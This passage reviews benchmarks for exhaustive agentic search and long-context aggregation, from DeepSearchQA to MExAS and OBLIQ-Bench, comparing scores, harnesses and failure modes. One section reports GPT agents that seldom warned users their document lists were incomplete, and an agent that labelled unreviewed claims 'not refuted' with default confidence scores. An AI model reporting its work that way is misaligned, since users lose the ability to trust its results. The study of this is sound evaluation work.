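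Differences that small are not enough to rank the models. When Jeong ran three other models three times each on thirty of the tasks, the standard deviation of row F1 was between 1.6 and 4.0 points, so only gaps of more than about five points are dependable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model with openly available weights, was further behind at 45.0%, but it cost $0.23 per table, compared with $0.87 for GPT-5.5. Three models that Korean developers built for the language scored between 17.5% and 24.4%, so specializing in Korean did not make up for weaker searching or table-filling.

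The Korean tables average 64 cells besides the keys, while WideSearch tables have well over a thousand cells in all. A smaller table offers fewer chances to make a mistake, so the difference between the 19.3% and o3's 4.5% on WideSearch shouldn't be read as a year's progress.

GPT-5.5 completed a surprisingly large number of tables. If each row had an independent 53.7% chance of being right, even the smallest tables, with eight rows, would be entirely correct less than 1% of the time. Errors must therefore cluster, leaving some tables entirely correct and others with few correct rows. This is plausible because a single good source can supply a whole table, while a column that the agent cannot find or misunderstands makes every row wrong.

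Row F1 fell from the easy tier to the hard one for every model, with a larger drop for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (42.6% to 18.8%) than for GPT-5.5 (58.9% to 48.1%). Membership F1 hardly changed and even rose in the hard tier. Agents could easily lay out a grid of provinces and elections, or teams and seasons, but often failed to fill it in correctly. Because the hard tier combines wide tables with two-part keys, it is unclear which of the two contributed more to the drop.

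The number of rows, by contrast, made almost no difference. Pooled over the models, row F1 was 35.4% for tables with 8 to 15 rows, 31.2% for those with 16 to 30, and 35.0% for larger ones. Jeong attributes this to many of the largest sets being sports seasons, which an agent can enumerate systematically. Thirty of the 45 hard tables are of this type. Because the comparison mixes size with subject matter, larger sets might well be harder if the subject were the same.

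The finding also may not extend to tables as large as the 533-row concert table, where an agent is more likely to run out of context or stop early. No table in Ko-WideSearch has more than 46 rows, so an agent can usually hold all of its results in the context window.

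## Web benchmarks that ask for a complete list of answers

Some benchmarks ask only for a list of names, so an agent can't lose credit for a wrong date or phone number. Early benchmarks of this kind relied on Wikipedia. QAMPARI (2022) has questions such as which players the Brooklyn Nets drafted. QUEST (2023) combines Wikipedia categories into requests such as "shorebirds that are not sandpipers". Both assume that Wikipedia's text contains the evidence for every answer, so a system with a full copy of Wikipedia could in principle find the complete list.

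*MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its questions draw on 43.3 Wikipedia pages on average, compared with 13 in QAMPARI and 10.5 in QUEST. Crowd workers wrote the benchmark's 1,315 questions from the point of view of someone who might want the answer, such as a history professor or an amateur chef. One question is whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing parties to have a woman as leader. The answer is short, but it depends on the leader and orientation of every party, and the evidence is spread over 719 pages.

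The team gave the questions to 15 models without any search tools, so the main results reflect what the models remember and how well they reason. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an F1 of 61.2% (68.1% precision and 59.5% recall). In a separate test, GPT-4o answered the 8,549 intermediate questions that call for a list. Its precision was between 75% and 80%, but its recall fell sharply as the expected list got longer.

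Giving GPT-4o all the evidence for the full questions raised its F1 by about ten points, to roughly 59%. Giving it the 20 best matches from a keyword search instead lowered its score by more than 12 points. Twenty passages can't cover a question that needs hundreds of pages, but the drop below the no-search score means the extra text also did harm. Wolfson and colleagues did not test agents that search repeatedly, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents.

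### DeepSearchQA

DeepSearchQA moves this kind of task to the open web. Google released it in December 2025 alongside a new version of its Gemini Deep Research agent (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025, *Build with Gemini Deep Research*). The paper followed in January 2026. Its 900 prompts cover 17 fields, including politics, finance, health and history. Each prompt specifies a date or a fixed source, such as the 2020 census, so the correct answer does not change, though a source page can still disappear. Three reviewers researched each answer independently.

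Some prompts have a single answer, and others have a set of answers. The set can be all the items that meet a condition (an enumeration) or the answers to several sub-questions (a composite).

The request mentioned earlier, for countries of one to two million people with high life expectancy and measles immunization, is an enumeration. The agent first needs the World Bank's 2023 population figures for every country, so that it can keep the countries in that range. It then removes those below the threshold for life expectancy, and then those below the threshold for immunization. The prompt also excludes countries with no immunization figure for 2023, so the agent has to distinguish a figure that does not exist from one it failed to find. If it overlooks a country in the population step, no later step will reveal the omission.

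An omission can cause more errors when the prompt involves a ranking. One prompt starts with British cities where the average house costs less than £200,000, narrows them to the five English cities with the most green space, then to the three of those with the highest employment, and finally removes any with a clean air zone. If an agent overlooks one of the five greenest cities, the sixth takes its place, which can both remove a correct city from the answer and add a wrong one.

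Gupta and colleagues put each response into one of four classes:

- **Fully correct:** every item in the answer key and nothing else.
- **Correct with extraneous answers:** every item in the key, plus at least one that is not.
- **Partly correct:** some of the items in the key but not all, with or without wrong ones.
- **Fully incorrect:** none of the items in the key.

A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides which items match. The table gives percentage results for seven of the ten systems. The "partly correct" column is 100% minus the sum of the other three classes.

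| System | Fully correct | Correct with extras | Partly correct | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 19.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 | 9.9 | 20.8 | 12.8 | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 11.7 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9 | 5.9 | 22.9 | 45.3 | 43.0 |
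| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0 | 4.2 | 21.2 | 50.7 | 40.2 |

The top two systems are effectively tied on fully correct responses, since each figure has a margin of error of about three points. Google's agent had fewer complete failures, which helped its F1. Google developed both the benchmark and this agent, and its subsidiary Kaggle ran the final evaluation.

These percentages are not comparable with the share of complete tables in WideSearch, partly because they include single-answer prompts, on which an agent needs to find only one item and cannot be partly correct. Gupta and colleagues report only combined scores for single-answer and set prompts. If a third of the prompts had single answers and an agent got 80% of those right, an overall score of 66% would mean that it got 59% of the sets right. Composite prompts also count as sets, although an agent can answer their separate questions without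 searching exhaustively.

On OpenRouter's leaderboards, GPT-5.6 Sol got 73.6% of the DeepSearchQA prompts fully correct but completed only 21.0% of the WideSearch tables, with the same search engine (Perplexity) and a budget of 25 search turns. DeepSearchQA's single-answer prompts can explain only some of that gap, and the size of the WideSearch tables probably accounts for much of the rest.

### Scores from newer models

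Developers now report scores above 90%. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, gives 94.2% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 94.4% for the earlier Mythos Preview. LLM Reference's *Gemini Deep Research Max Preview* gives 93.3% for a later version of Google's agent. That figure comes from a Google chart that does not name the measure, which is probably F1. LLM Reference also lists an F1 of 95.0% for Kimi K3, but the developer, Moonshot, did not disclose the harness or the judge.

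The January table gives Claude Opus 4.5 an F1 of 40.2%, while Wizwand's *Deep Search Question Answering on Deep SearchQA*, a page that collects published results, lists the same model at 80. The gap is probably too large to come from a different choice of measure, so the harness is the more likely explanation. The low Claude scores in the January table are therefore poor evidence of how well those models can search.

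In *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, Anthropic's Mengting Li (2026) describes the company's harness and recommends a setup in which the model writes Python code to search the web and open pages. Only what the code prints enters the context window. The code can call each tool up to 10,000 times per request. The harness also gives the model its total token limit so that it can pace itself "instead of giving up early". The judge is Claude Opus 4.6, which could decide some borderline matches differently from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li says that differences in harness settings are a common reason for lower scores in outside evaluations.

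OpenRouter uses the same simple harness as in its WideSearch runs, without page access or code. It reports only the share of fully correct responses, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its figures are more comparable to the "fully correct" column than to the developers' scores. Claude Opus 5 has the best result, 77.0% on 745 of the questions. That is 11 points above the best system in the January table, even though OpenRouter's harness is more limited. As with WideSearch, some of the gain could come from memorization.

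The search budget makes a large difference. The figures below are percentages of fully correct responses with Perplexity as the search engine.

| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns | Cost per question at 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9 | 64.7 | 76.5 | $1.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.1 | 59.8 | 73.6 | $0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.0 | 60.0 | 73.0 | $0.10 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on DeepSearchQA rose 28 points between one turn and 25 turns, while its share of complete WideSearch tables rose eight points. One reason may be that many DeepSearchQA prompts require a chain of searches, in which the agent needs the result of the first search to make the second. The Luna results cover only 100 questions, so the small gap between Luna and the higher-scoring Sol is not meaningful.

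Small models lag well behind. Three search agents with four to eight billion parameters score between 29.2 and 36.7 on Wizwand's list.

### Stopping too early and adding too much

One DeepSearchQA prompt asks which major US airports improved their ranking for on-time arrivals between 2023 and 2024 and had an on-time rate of 77.0% to 81.5% in 2024. GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that apparently contained all the data, but replied that it could not open the file and stopped. The Gemini agent also found the data, but went on to other sources and got part of the answer. A tool for opening spreadsheets might have solved the problem, but GPT-5 Pro could also have kept looking.

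OpenRouter published a run in which an agent had to find the universities that were in all three of the world top 20, the US top 10 and the arts and humanities top 10 in the QS rankings for 2021. The five correct answers are Columbia, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. The agent named only Harvard and Yale, with 55% confidence, and never searched specifically for the US ranking. It could have avoided stopping early, because the question named the three lists to check.

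Over-retrieval is the opposite error. Gupta and colleagues describe an agent that includes Pluto in a list of the planets, and another that names New Hampshire and Vermont as the states bordering Maine, when only New Hampshire does. In both cases the extra item is closely related to the correct ones. An agent may also add an item to avoid choosing, for example by answering "Brazil and Italy" when asked who won the 1994 World Cup.

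GPT-5 Pro was asked which botanists with papers in a section of the Sherardian Library had never been Sherardian Professor of Botany. It listed the botanists correctly but did not remove the ones who had held the post. This looks more like a failure to apply one of the conditions than a failure of the stopping criterion, which is what Gupta and colleagues call it, because stopping sooner would not have removed the professors.

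F1 can reward some over-retrieval. Suppose an agent has submitted $s$ items, of which $c$ are correct, and the key has $g$ items. Adding another item that has a probability $p$ of being correct raises the expected F1 if

$$\frac{2(c+p)}{s+g+1} > \frac{2c}{s+g}, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \frac{c}{s+g} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

An agent with an F1 of 80% gains on average by adding any answer with more than a 40% chance of being right. Under OpenRouter's all-or-nothing scoring, the same guess lowers the chance of success if the rest of the list is complete and correct. An agent tuned for one measure may therefore do worse on the other.

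In the January results, the best agent returned a complete list with extras in 10.3% of cases and a partly correct list in 13.7%. Some of the partly correct lists had both omissions and wrong items, so over-retrieval was at least nearly as common as partial omission. o3 Deep Research gave partly correct responses about twice as often as complete ones with extras.

### When a search finds nothing

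When a search finds nothing new, the list may be complete, but the search engine may also have failed to return the right page, or the page may use another name for the item.

How much an empty search reveals depends on whether it could have found the missing item. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one item is still missing, and that each search has an independent 30% chance of finding it if it exists. After five searches without a result, the chance that it exists falls to about 14%:

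$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7^5}{0.5 \times 0.7^5 + 0.5} \approx 0.14$$

But if all five searches were in English and the only page about the item is in Korean, they may have had no chance of finding it, in which case the probability would still be 50%. An authoritative list, such as the World Bank's list of countries in the measles task, avoids this problem.

*Hunt Globally* (Vinogradov, Vinogradova and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for the searches investors make for new drugs, such as a request for every drug in development for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Investors have no such list to consult. Companies often announce early-stage drugs only in the local press, and the same drug may appear under a development code, a brand name and several transliterations.

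Nobody has a complete answer key for such a request, so the team started with known drugs and had requests written to match them. AI agents searched the trade press of ten regions in the local languages and collected 1,255 candidates. The team removed invalid entries and drugs with wide international coverage, which left 798. A model then wrote requests that a particular drug would satisfy, without revealing its name, using 48 real investor requests as a guide. Experts checked the final pairs of requests and drugs. The test set has 22 requests, each with one known drug.

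Recall here is the share of requests for which the agent's list includes the known drug. This measure is unusual because the other drugs on the list don't affect it. It estimates how likely an agent is to find an obscure drug, but not what share of all qualifying drugs it found for any one request. The team found each drug before writing the request, which reduces bias in the answer key. A key built by searching for answers to the request would tend to include drugs that such searches find easily. Some bias remains, since every drug in the benchmark had some press coverage.

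For precision, a model judge with web access checks every drug on the list against the request. The results below are percentages.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioptic Agent | 73.0 | 87.7 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 63.6 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 54.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.4 | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.4 | 64.8 | 46.6 |
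| GPT-5.2 | 18.2 | 68.3 | 28.7 |

With 22 requests, the recall figures are very uncertain. The Bioptic Agent found about 16 of the known drugs and Gemini 3.1 Deep Think found 14, so the lead in recall is about two drugs. The lead in precision is much larger. However, the company that built the benchmark also makes the Bioptic Agent, and the component the agent uses to check drugs against a request also helped validate the test requests. In an audit, experts agreed with 88% of the matches that the precision judge had accepted.

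The Bioptic Agent runs on GPT-5.2, searches in both English and Chinese, and keeps generating new search angles. Vinogradov and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 in a simple loop that gave it the drugs found so far and asked only for new ones. The loop's F1 rose more slowly and leveled off much lower. They attribute this to the loop returning to similar sources after exhausting the obvious ones. Within the loop, the lack of new results could easily have looked like a sign that the list was complete. The Bioptic Agent's F1 also leveled off, at around 80%, with more than a quarter of the known drugs still missing.

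## Finding every matching document in a fixed collection

Nobody knows how many qualifying drugs the Bioptic Agent missed for any one request. Wu, Wen and colleagues point out in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) that checking that a search is complete requires a complete answer key. Researchers can create one for a closed collection by labeling every document in it.

Searches of this kind are older than language models. In technology-assisted review, which law firms use to find the relevant documents in a lawsuit, software ranks documents and people judge them. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) explains that researchers evaluate such systems relative to a judging budget $J$, the number of documents that people may assess. One way to set it is $J = aR + b$, where $R$ is the number of known relevant documents. With $a = 2$ and $b = 100$, a collection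 with 500 relevant documents allows 1,100 judgments. An AI agent usually decides how much to read, so an evaluator has to measure its coverage and resource use as well as its recall.

### Ten labeled collections

Zhang and colleagues published MExAS in November 2026. They built its ten collections from research datasets that already had a label for each document, and sampled the qualifying documents to make up about 5% of each collection.

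| Collection | Field | Documents | Tokens (millions) | What the agent must find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | Fact-checking | 290,956 | 15.5 | statements that contradict their passage |
| HoVer | Fact-checking | 7,248 | 7.0 | claims without support in the attached articles |
| FEVEROUS | Fact-checking | 50,505 | 7.2 | claims that conflict with the attached evidence |
| Codeforces + CodeNet | Programming | 6,109 | 5.1 | programs that an online judge rejected |
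| CaseHOLD | Law | 50,579 | 12.7 | court passages with the wrong summary of a cited ruling |
| CLERC | Law | 60,139 | 25.3 | passages whose hidden citation is to a given case |
| CUAD | Law | 8,306 | 0.7 | contract clauses of a given type |
| Evidence Inference 2.0 | Medicine | 8,162 | 52.3 | trial comparisons with a significant decrease in the outcome |
| MedQA+ | Medicine | 4,676 | 0.6 | clinical notes with a medical error |
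| BioDEX | Medicine | 7,108 | 25.7 | papers reporting a given drug reaction |

CLERC's documents are 300-word passages from US federal court decisions, each centered on a citation of an earlier case. Zhang and colleagues replaced that citation, and every other reference to the same case, with a placeholder. For each of four questions, the agent has to find every passage whose missing citation is to a particular Supreme Court decision. One question is about *United States v. Leon*, which allows courts to admit evidence that the police seized in good faith under a defective warrant. A qualifying passage lists the situations in which the good-faith rule does not apply, such as when false information in an affidavit misled the judge who issued the warrant. The passage never names *Leon*, but a lawyer would recognize the case from the list. The collection has 2,244 passages that cite *Leon*. The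 passages that don't qualify for any of the four questions cite 73 other cases on searches and seizures, so the agent can't identify the qualifying passages by their general topic alone.

Each paper in BioDEX describes at least one harmful drug reaction. The agent has to find the papers for each of five reactions, including acute kidney injury (463 papers) and pyrexia, the medical term for fever (312 papers). A paper qualifies if the reaction is in the safety report that drug-safety staff filed with the US Food and Drug Administration after reading the paper. Searching for the reaction's name isn't enough, because some papers use an everyday word such as "fever" and others mention a condition that the patient had before taking any drug. One qualifying paper describes a patient with Parkinson's disease who received a heart pump. The paper attributes his kidney injury partly to his Parkinson's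 drug, levodopa, because levodopa widens the blood vessels.

The team tested GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra in Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. In each run, the agent worked without internet access in an isolated folder that contained the question and one file per document. It could search the files and write and run programs, and it had to save a list of the qualifying documents. For the main results, the team drew ten random half-size samples of each collection, which gave 100 runs per agent.

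### Results on the half-size samples

| Agent | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9 | 81.9 | 64.4 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 65.0 | 69.6 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 64.9 | 62.8 | 56.4 |

These are averages over the ten tasks, so each F1 differs from the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside it. Even the best agent missed almost a fifth of the qualifying documents. Its average recall on BioDEX was 78.1%, and at that rate it would miss about 50 of the roughly 230 papers on acute kidney injury in a half-size sample.

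Recall varied widely between tasks. All three agents had a recall above 90% on CUAD and MedQA+, whose half-size samples have only about 300,000 tokens each and could fit in the largest context windows. On NLI, recall was 20.3% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 26.0% for GPT-6-Astra and 75.4% for Opus 5.5. On CaseHOLD, none of the agents found much more than a third of the wrong summaries. Opus 5.5 found 34.2%, even though it or its sub-agents received most of the text of 81% of the passages. Low coverage cannot explain most of what it missed.

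Results also varied between samples of the same collection. GPT-6.1-Sol's recall ranged from 22.6% to 77.4% on the programming task, and Opus 5.5's ranged from 31.4% to 83.6% on NLI. A single run could therefore be a very misleading measure of an agent's performance.

### What happens as a collection grows

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of collection size by running each agent three times on 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of every collection. The questions and labels stayed the same, so label errors are unlikely to explain a change in recall. The table gives average recall at 10% and 100%.

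| Agent | 10% of the collection | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 84.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 80.0% | 48.4% |

GPT-6-Astra and Opus 5.5 were level on the smallest collections. As the collections grew, GPT-6-Astra's recall fell to 77.6%, then 70.9%, 63.1% and 53.1%. Precision changed much less; Opus 5.5's, for example, fell from 62.1% to 58.4%.

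The GPT agents still found more documents in larger collections, but not in proportion. Judging by average recall, GPT-6.1-Sol found about six times as many qualifying documents when there were ten times as many to find. When it searched a quarter of the NLI collection, most of the text of 4,510 documents entered its context. When it searched the full collection, that number fell to 1,338. Opus 5.5 maintained its recall on most tasks by dividing the documents among sub-agents.

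Larger collections also hurt agents that need only one answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 direct access to the files behind 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, then added unrelated web pages to the collection. Doubling it to about 200,000 documents lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5% and 20 of the runs had reached their tool-call limit. The number of relevant documents stayed the same in that experiment, whereas in MExAS it grew along with the number of irrelevant ones.

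### Searching with hand-written rules

The GPT agents handled large collections mostly by running filtering rules over them instead of reading them.

In the full-size NLI run, one of GPT-6.1-Sol's rules flagged a pair of texts when most of the words following a negation in one also appeared in the other. The rule wrongly flagged as contradictory a statement that many places on Earth "do not have friendly people" and a passage praising the scenery and friendly people of one place. The agent tightened its rules after finding such mistakes, and 63% of the 3,260 pairs it finally submitted were correct.

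Other contradictions involve no negation. One qualifying statement describes Mauritania as officially a People's Republic, while its passage gives the official name as the Islamic Republic of Mauritania. A rule that looks for negations, numbers or dates would miss this contradiction.

A similar problem arose on FEVEROUS, where GPT-6-Astra screened claims by looking for words that did not appear in the evidence. One false claim swapped the ratings two reviewers had given. Both numbers were in the evidence, so the screen did not flag the claim. In the programming task, GPT-6.1-Sol ran the programs on the sample inputs printed with each problem and investigated the ones that failed. But the judge had also used hidden tests, and 221 of the 305 rejected programs passed every sample. GPT-6.1-Sol missed 197 of those 221.

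Keyword rules do much better when the documents share a vocabulary. On the half-size CLERC samples, GPT-6-Astra reached 74.0% recall and 91.6% precision, even though its context included most of the text of only 0.7% of the passages. Courts tend to repeat the key phrases of a famous decision, which probably gave its rules phrases to match. Opus 5.5 also used keyword rules on CLERC and BioDEX and sent only the matching excerpts to its sub-agents.

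These coverage figures, like the "never shown" label, depend on each document's unique five-word sequences, the set $G_i$ for document $i$. Zhang and colleagues left out the document's identifier, so that printing a list of file names would not count as reading. With $T$ as the set of word sequences in the results of the agent's tool calls, the document's exposure is

$$c_i = \frac{|G_i \cap T|}{|G_i|}$$

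A document is "never shown" if $c_i = 0$ and "mostly shown" if $c_i$ is at least one half. The comparison uses only unique sequences, so a stock phrase cannot make hundreds of documents look as if the agent had opened them. For Claude Code, the count also includes text that reached only a sub-agent. The measure records the text available to a model, which may be more than the model used.

In the full-size NLI run, 99% of the answers the agent missed were never shown to it. In the GPT agents' runs on NLI, CLERC and CaseHOLD, the share was 84% to 98%. When a qualifying document was mostly shown, the agent returned it 91% of the time. Reading everything might not raise recall to 91%, though. Agents often open documents because a rule has already flagged them, and those may be the easiest to recognize.

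A method that misses many relevant documents can still be good at finding a single answer. Li and colleagues compared two ways of giving the small model GPT-5.4 nano access to the BrowseComp-Plus documents. It answered 73% of 100 questions correctly with file-search commands and 45% with a search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning. But the file commands brought up 28.0% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 56.7% for the search tool. After finding a useful document, the agent with file commands could look closely at the right lines in it.

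### What the agents said about completeness

A user who receives a list of 3,260 documents needs to know whether the agent checked the rest. Zhang and colleagues examined whether the agent admitted, in its final message for each of the 300 half-size runs, that results might be missing or that it had not checked some documents. The GPT agents made no such admission in 184 of their 200 runs. Opus 5.5 made one in 72 of its 100 runs, and in another 27 it mentioned only a limitation of its method, such as keyword filtering.

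The 16 GPT admissions (six from GPT-6.1-Sol and ten from GPT-6-Astra) were all on NLI or FEVEROUS. One read, "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed". None of the 20 GPT runs on CLERC included a warning, although the models saw most of the text of fewer than 1% of the passages. The lack of warnings on MedQA+ matters less, because the models saw most of the text of more than 80% of the notes.

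In one of its FEVEROUS runs, GPT-6-Astra created a file, in addition to its list of answers, with a verdict and a confidence level for each of 25,252 claims. By default, the agent's program marked claims that the model had not reviewed as "not refuted", with a confidence of 0.72 to 0.9 based only on how many of the claim's words appeared in the evidence. A reader could easily mistake these defaults for judgments, so it would have been better to give no verdict on those claims.

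The appendix on this audit defines the categories but doesn't specify whether people or a model sorted the messages, or how often two judges would agree. The instructions required a file of results but no assessment of the agents' thoroughness. The two harnesses may also lead agents to write different kinds of closing message. The counts are good evidence that a user can't rely on the GPT agents in Codex to volunteer a warning, but they don't show that these agents claimed to have read everything.

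### Inherited labels and unequal harnesses

To check the inherited labels, the team had GPT-6.2-Sol review 1,000 of the agents' supposed false positives, 100 from each task. It judged that 58.5% of them did qualify. The share was 95% on HoVer but zero on CLERC, where the label records which case the court cited. If GPT-6.2-Sol is right, the agents' true precision is much higher than the published figures. True recall could be higher or lower, because the collections probably also contain unlabeled answers that no agent returned.

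Zhang and colleagues argue that label errors should not change how the agents rank on precision. The reviewer, GPT-6.2-Sol, attributed a larger share of false positives to bad labels for the GPT agents (61% and 63%) than for Opus 5.5 (52%), but correcting those labels would only widen the GPT agents' existing lead. GPT-6.2-Sol may share some judgments with the other two OpenAI models, so a review by human experts would be more convincing.

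The comparison between companies is less reliable. Each GPT model ran in Codex and Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, which has built-in support for sub-agents, so differences in their scores could come from the model or the harness. To save money, the team also restricted the sub-agents to Haiku 5.5, a weaker model. Stronger sub-agents might have raised Opus's scores, at a higher cost. Each agent's 100 runs also cover only ten tasks, with overlapping samples of the same documents.

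### Documents that a model can recognize but not find

Contradictions are hard to search for because no particular wording marks them. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) has five search tasks built around properties that documents have but don't state. One query is for tweets that implicitly link rising energy costs to fighting abroad and blocked shipping routes. In one matching tweet, the writer complains to a pet shop that 24 tins of dog food have gone up from £30.99 to £37.79, and asks whether they are coming through the Strait of Hormuz. A tweet explaining outright that disruption in the strait could raise prices does not match, although its wording is much closer to the query's.

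The team wanted to know whether such documents are hard to find or hard to recognize. For each task $t$ they define a gap,

$$\text{gap}(t) = V_t - R_t$$

where $R_t$ is the best score of any practical search system and $V_t$ is the best score of a powerful model that reads the query and the candidate documents together. To estimate $V_t$, they took about 300 documents that search systems had returned for a query, added every known qualifying document, and had GPT-5.2 rank them all by comparing small batches. The table shows what percentage of the qualifying documents ended up in the first 100 places.

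| What the query asks for | Documents in the collection | Best search system | GPT-5.2 ranking the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with an implicit stance | 72,122 | 22.9 | 74.2 |
| Chatbot conversations with a given failure | 507,729 | 12.9 | 82.8 |
| Math problems that need the same technique | 3,508 | 45.6 | 80.6 |
| Prose by the same author | 10,389 | 35.7 | 79.7 |
| A half-remembered exchange in Congress | 213,650 | 18.5 | 100.0 |

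The last column overstates GPT-5.2's advantage, because even a random ordering of 300 candidates would put a third of the qualifying ones in the first 100. But the gap remains under a stricter test. In the congressional exchanges, each query has only one correct passage. GPT-5.2 ranked that passage in the top ten 95.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% for the best search system.

Letting GPT-5.2 direct the search did not reliably help. In each of four rounds, it wrote a query, received 25 documents and took notes for the next round. It did as well as any other system on the congressional exchanges. When the task was to find prose by the same author, it found only 3.8% of the qualifying texts, against 35.7% for the best search system without GPT-5.2. Tchuindjo and colleagues suggest that turning prose into search terms keeps its topic and discards its style.

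This agent could see at most 100 documents per query and could not run programs over the collection, so its scores don't show how the agents in MExAS would do. The two benchmarks also differ in their labels. For most OBLIQ-Bench tasks, a model described each document's hidden property, grouped documents with similar descriptions, and wrote a query for each group. Judging some of the other documents that the search systems returned raised the average number of qualifying tweets per query from 11.7 to 16.6. The original key was therefore missing about 30% of the known answers, and more may still be missing. MExAS has a label for every document. To separate finding matching documents from recognizing them, it uses a similar comparison, with a small sample in place of the search.

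Training a search system for such queries narrows the gap. In *OBLIQ-IR*, Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter system on artificial queries about hidden properties. Its top 100 results included 34.4% of the qualifying tweets and 31.1% of the qualifying congressional passages, but it did not do well on the chatbot conversations. The team chose its training methods with the benchmark's categories in mind, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds of query.

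Looking further down the rankings also finds more matches. The top 1,000 results contained 63% of the qualifying tweets, 51% of the congressional passages and 87% of the math problems. But a model would still have to read all 1,000 for every query, and in the math task that is more than a quarter of the collection.

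## Counting and aggregating over all of a long input

GPT-5.6 Sol's context window holds 1.05 million tokens, enough for all of *War and Peace*, which *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 753,000 tokens. A model with the whole book in its context can still fail to take all of the text into account, even though it can't stop a search too early or leave a file unopened.

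A language model's attention mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the input that are relevant to what the model is writing. This suits a retrieval question, such as where a character was born, because one sentence holds the answer. An aggregation question, such as how many times the characters lie to each other, requires the model to identify every lie and count them.

Recent models score much higher on retrieval than on aggregation. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with inputs of up to a million. Sandlund (*Trained Agentic Context Management*, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 whole documents from the synthetic half of Oolong and from RULER, where eight of the 13 tasks are needle tests. The scores below are percentages.

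| Test | 10K tokens | 20K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| Oolong, synthetic | 71.8 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |

Sandlund used only 30 Oolong questions per length, so any one of those scores could easily be off by 15 points. But the Oolong scores fall with every increase in length except one, while the RULER scores stay level up to 320,000 tokens, which is less than a third of the model's context window.

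### Word counts, reviews and databases

RULER was an early attempt to go beyond needle tests. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, included two tasks about word frequency. In one, the input is a long list of words, and the model has to name the ten that appear most often. In the other, the frequencies follow a steep curve and the model names the top three. The word of rank $k$ in a list of $N$ words appears about

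$$\frac{N k^{-\alpha}}{\zeta(\alpha)}$$

times, where $\zeta(\alpha)$ is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to $N$. With $\alpha = 2$, the second-ranked word appears a quarter as often as the first.

Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models with claimed context windows of at least 32,000 tokens on 13 tasks. Only about half performed satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens, where satisfactory meant reaching the score of a small model, Llama 2 7B, on inputs of 4,000 tokens.

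The word tasks don't strictly require the whole input. According to *One ruler to measure them all* (2025), which adapts RULER to 26 languages, each common word in the original setting appears 30 times and every other word appears three times. A model that read a random half of the list would see each common word about 15 times and no other word more than three times, so it could still name the ten common words. The adaptation adds a harder setting in which common words appear 20 times and the others ten times. A model that read only half of that list would often give the wrong answer.

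An agent with a command line may not need to read the list, because it can run a program to count identical words. Belcak and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol command-line access and tested them on seven long-input benchmarks, including RULER. The models lost little or no accuracy when the harness kept their contexts short, typically at 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. This is good evidence that these seven benchmarks don't require a large context window, but they did not include Oolong.

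ZeroSCROLLS, a 2023 collection of long-text tests, has a task in which the model receives many reviews of a product and has to give the percentage that are positive. A word-counting program can't do this because it requires judging each review. Bertsch and colleagues call this task the closest ancestor of Oolong.

HoloBench, introduced in *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs* (Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani, 2024), asks questions about database rows that have been turned into sentences, such as one giving a soccer player's height, weight and date of birth. Each of the 90 questions has an equivalent SQL query. Running the query on the rows in the input produces the answer key, so the team could make inputs of any length without human annotators.

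This also let them separate the length of the input from the amount of relevant information in it. When they kept the relevant text at 2,000 tokens and added irrelevant rows, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.5% at 4,000 tokens to 52.0% at 64,000. When half of the input was relevant at every length, it fell to 37.5%. The other models tested in both settings also lost more when the relevant text grew with the input. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the score credits correct rows without penalizing extra ones, so the difference between the drops matters more than their size.

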